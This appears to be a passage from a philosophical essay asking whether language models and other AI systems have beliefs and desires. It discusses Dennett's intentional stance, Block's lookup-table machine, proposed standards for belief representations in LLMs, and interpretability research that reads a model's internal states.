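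No belief or desire always produces one particular behavior, either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block repeats an argument by Chisholm and Peter Geach about someone who wants an ice cream cone. He will take the cone only if he knows what it is (and doesn't suspect it's a tube of axle grease) and has no stronger desire, such as to avoid owing anyone a favor. The frog's signal, by contrast, leads to a snap of the tongue more or less regardless of what else is going on in the frog. To attribute a belief, we therefore also have to attribute desires and other beliefs, and we need a way to tell whether the whole set is right.

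### Patterns that other descriptions miss

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, claims that any system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The stance predicts behavior from the whole set of beliefs and desires attributed to the system. Dennett thinks an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in a system that the stance already predicts, so he doesn't start with internal states that have content and then ask which of them are beliefs.

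We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact that does not depend on who is watching. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, and so would have no use for talk of beliefs. Dennett replies that they would still miss something. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares, but unless they also saw him as wanting the shares, they would not realize that countless other movements, even another broker's, would have affected the market in the same way.

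Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with a picture of 900 dots, in which every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If ten dots are the wrong color, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list takes 100 bits, and the rule adds only a few more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anybody finds that description.

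Attributing beliefs and desires to a system can make it much easier to predict. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step, and each cell turns on or off depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. Someone could in principle arrange the cells so that they worked as a chess computer. We would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to predict its next move from the rule for cells. If we instead took what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and treated the computer as having beliefs about the game and a desire to win, we would only need to look for a good move. We would sometimes be wrong, but Dennett thinks avoiding so much calculation is worth many errors.

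The chess computer in this example learns nothing, so Dennett evidently does not require learning. Learning still matters to him, because one of his rules for using the stance is to credit a system with whatever truths are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If a system never took in anything new, this rule would soon stop predicting its behavior.

Learning can also give a system more connections to the world. An ordinary thermostat has so few that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that notices shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until its states have practically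 only one interpretation.

The argument would be the same if engineers built in all of these abilities. In practice they would struggle, because a system with ten percent more inputs can be many times more complex to design. Dennett points out that the brain somehow avoids this problem and keeps learning new words and new behavior almost without limit. For him, then, learning is a source of the flexibility that makes talk of belief useful, but it does not give a state its content.

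Dennett's view has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do, but attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to her. Each is usually right, and they make their mistakes on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will take her own life, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett holds that even if Brown is right about this, Jones's interpretation may be just as good overall, and that there would then be no further fact about which set of beliefs was really Ella's. One failed prediction need not refute an interpretation, but few people would agree that nothing else about Ella could settle what she intended. Fodor would look for the answer in her brain, because he thinks beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match the pattern in behavior.

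### A conversation from a table

Block also thinks that behavior is not enough, and he supports this with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in that time in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

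The machine even seems to learn. If the judge says her name is Ruth and asks for it forty minutes later, the machine answers correctly because the programmers foresaw that conversation. We could have predicted this answer by supposing that the machine believed her name was Ruth. So for an hour it appears to satisfy Dennett's criterion, although it neither learns nor reasons.

Dennett could answer that nobody will ever build Block's lookup-table machine. If the judge had just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, covering twenty turns would take 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, branches, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that converses sensibly must produce its replies without storing every branch, and Dennett says that for this reason his criterion severely limits what a believer can be like inside. The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be such a table, though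 it can memorize particular answers. But Block needs the machine only to be possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Prediction from the intentional stance may be good evidence that a machine people can build has beliefs, but Block's example shows that it is not a satisfactory definition of belief.

Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies. We can predict the radio's replies by attributing beliefs, but the beliefs belong to the person at the other end. The pattern in the machine's replies is also real, but it comes from what the programmers thought of beforehand. A machine's behavior may therefore show a real pattern of belief even though the beliefs belong to someone else.

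Block thinks that if people gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it displayed would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to develop it. He doesn't claim that intelligence strictly requires learning, and he admits that he can't say exactly what kind of internal processing it does require. He doesn't think this processing must resemble ours, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently.

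*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two views. On *pure interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs if somebody can interpret it as having them. On *supplemented interpretationism*, it must also meet some background condition. People usually add a condition to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, and Block's machine is another reason to add one. Dretske's theory suggests a strict condition, that the state behind the answer "Ruth" must have come to control answers because of what it indicated. A weaker condition would exclude only replies that a machine copies from a list.

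### Four standards for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that concern what happens inside a language model. They had a practical reason for looking there. To find out which of two claims a person considers more likely, we can offer her a dollar if the first is true or a dollar if the second is, and see which bet she takes. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. The model's internal activity, on the other hand, is completely open to inspection, and researchers can change it and see what happens. (Their point about behavior has become weaker now that models use tools and carry out long tasks.)

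They want to know whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks in deciding what to say. The more fully a representation meets four requirements, the more useful they think it is to call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The marks should mostly be right on settled questions that the model ought to know about. "Paris is the capital of France" is a fair test, but a claim about whether Keynesian economics is correct is not.
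- **Coherence.** The marks should fit together. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and mark the denial as false.
- **Uniformity.** The model should mark truth in the same way for different subjects, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers.
- **Use.** The marks should affect what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the mark.

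The accuracy requirement resembles Dennett's claim that believers mostly believe truths, since we could not make sense of anyone by attributing mainly false beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough to justify talk of beliefs, however. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that used a model's activity to classify sentences as true or false with impressive accuracy, but their sentences included no denials, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that, on one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once denials were included. The probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

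Even a better set of sentences may not distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check online", which is the disjunction problem again. Coherence alone doesn't help much, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent way to sort sentences. Uniformity would help, but in 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a model could represent truth differently even for closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Those results come from older models, so they are better evidence of how a test can fail than of what current models lack.

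The four requirements are also not equally relevant to whether a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity because it makes a representation useful to researchers. If a model kept track of truth in one way for geography and another way for arithmetic, they would allow that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. That seems right, since nobody would conclude that a person had no beliefs just because her brain stored facts about faces and facts about prices differently. Coherence and use are more plausibly part of what belief is. Block's machine would fail the use requirement, because it never assesses whether a sentence is true.

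None of the four requirements concerns how a representation came about. A network that matched a trained one by chance would also meet them, even if, as Dretske thinks, its states were not about anything. We can use the requirements to judge whether a state works like a belief, but we need a theory of content to determine what the belief is about. The requirements also apply to a single moment. People mostly keep their beliefs from one day to the next and change them when they learn something, whereas a model's representation of a fact may change during a conversation and revert afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what stability over time we should require.

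### Do current models have beliefs and desires?

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that the models have internal representations on all the leading theories of representation, but they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have stable dispositions to act. It is reasonable to separate these questions, because the experiments that found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT gave no evidence about whether the model had desires.

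*AI Wellbeing* goes further for "language agents", systems that combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning and carrying out actions. It concludes that they have beliefs and desires on every viable version of interpretationism, and also on theories that identify beliefs with certain dispositions to behave. The purchasing system is at least a candidate for having beliefs and desires. If we block its usual route to a supplier and it finds another, it is pursuing the purchase rather than following a fixed sequence of steps. On Butlin's account, whether the system has goals depends instead on what kind of learning produced the behavior, so a system could qualify on one account and not the other.

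Desires are often harder to identify than beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that wants to inform people and one that wants to deceive them would both do better with more true beliefs. We might therefore conclude from a model's success at a task that it knows a lot, but still not know what it is trying to achieve. To find out, we would need to observe it in situations where honesty and deception lead to different actions.

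Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the boldest position. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with people, that can know, want and wonder about things. They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes at once. They are right that the attitudes come in groups, since it would be odd to say that a chatbot knew the answer to a question but had no beliefs. But someone talking to Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list, would make sense of it the same way. So how we make sense of a chatbot can't by itself show that the attitudes are the chatbot's own.

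Chalmers is more concerned with how to find out which beliefs and desires a system has. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sets researchers the challenge of *thought logging*. A thought logger would take a full description of a system's computations, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of what it believes, wants and so on. For the purchasing system, the list might include "believes that the website is slow" and "wants to place the order by noon". He is open to including attitudes beyond the familiar human ones. Ideally, the logger would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. If content depends on a system's past, as Dretske and Millikan think, the logger would also need the system's training history.

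### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, presents what looks like a small part of a thought log. It describes a method, the *Jacobian lens*, for finding words that a model is disposed to say but may never say. The researchers calculate how a small change in the model's activity at one layer would affect its later outputs, and average the result over a thousand passages of text. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They call the part of the model's activity that the lens picks out the *J-space*.

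In one test, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote only the numbers, but as it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the answer. Anthropic reports that the model can also use such words. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

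A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without being interrupted. When they suppressed the representations that this training had put in the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. Learning what to say about a situation had therefore changed what the model did in it, which is good evidence that the model meets something like Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use.

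Finding "France" with the lens is weaker evidence of belief, because a single word is not a claim that could be true or false, and the basic version of the lens finds only single tokens. When a model reads web search results, for example, the lens might show the word "fake". The model might believe the results are fake, but it might also be wondering whether they are or considering what would follow if they were. To tell these apart, we would have to check whether the model relies on the results and whether its assessment reverses when somebody shows that they are genuine.

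The J-space may also be the wrong place to look for most beliefs. Anthropic says the model could still recall simple facts without the J-space. If so, much of what the model takes to be true about France affects its answers without going through the J-space. People likewise have many beliefs they are not thinking about at any given moment. The J-space seems closer to what a model currently has in mind than to everything it believes.

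Anthropic was studying its own models, but outsiders have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several discussions with one of the researchers in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Both are neuroscientists, and the comparison in the report's title comes from their field. In *global workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes.

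Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences. They are interested in *access consciousness*, which means only that information is available for reasoning, action and speech. Hugging Face likewise concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

As Dennett or Herrmann and Levinstein understand belief, a system can have beliefs without being conscious. It could be predictable from the intentional stance, or have coherent marks for truth that guide its answers, without experiencing anything. The same may be true of desire. *AI Wellbeing* considers it conceivable that an agent could act out of duty and take no pleasure in it, so wanting something need not involve feeling pleasure. Horgan, who thinks that original content comes from experience, would say that an unconscious system has no beliefs of its own. But his conclusion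 would depend on a theory of content, and would not follow from the role that beliefs play in action and reasoning.

### What people attribute to machines

Whether people attribute beliefs to a machine is a different question from whether it has any. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If somebody typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He also warns that people might make the opposite error and reject an intelligent machine merely because its answers sounded mechanical.

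Psychologists have studied such attributions more systematically. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people short picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of what the robot did and one that mentioned what it wanted or thought. On average they leaned slightly toward the mechanical explanation, but they favored the mental one for some stories. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024). About two thirds thought it might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more conscious experience to it.

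Neither study varied whether the system learned. An experimenter could show two groups the same film of a robot, telling one group that it had learned its behavior and the other that programmers had scripted every movement, though at least one of these descriptions would be false. If the first group mentioned beliefs more often, we would know that people consider learning relevant, but not whether they were right.

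Guglielmo Papagni and Sabine Koeszegi defend such attributions on practical grounds in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (2021). They argue that it is reasonable to treat complex artificial agents *as if* they had intentions, because people without technical training have no other workable way to understand and predict them in everyday life. They consider this ethical as long as the agents' design and capabilities are transparent.

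Helping people predict what a machine will do is a good reason to attribute beliefs and desires to it, even if the attributions aren't literally true. Someone who says her robot vacuum "wants" to get back to its charger will know not to stand in its way. Dennett would add that when an attribution predicts well because it captures a real pattern, little more may be needed for it to be true. But people also attribute mental states because it is comforting, or because a machine speaks in the first person, and those attributions can make their predictions worse. A user who thinks a chatbot remembers yesterday's conversation, when it keeps no record between sessions, may leave out a fact it needed to give her a safe answer.
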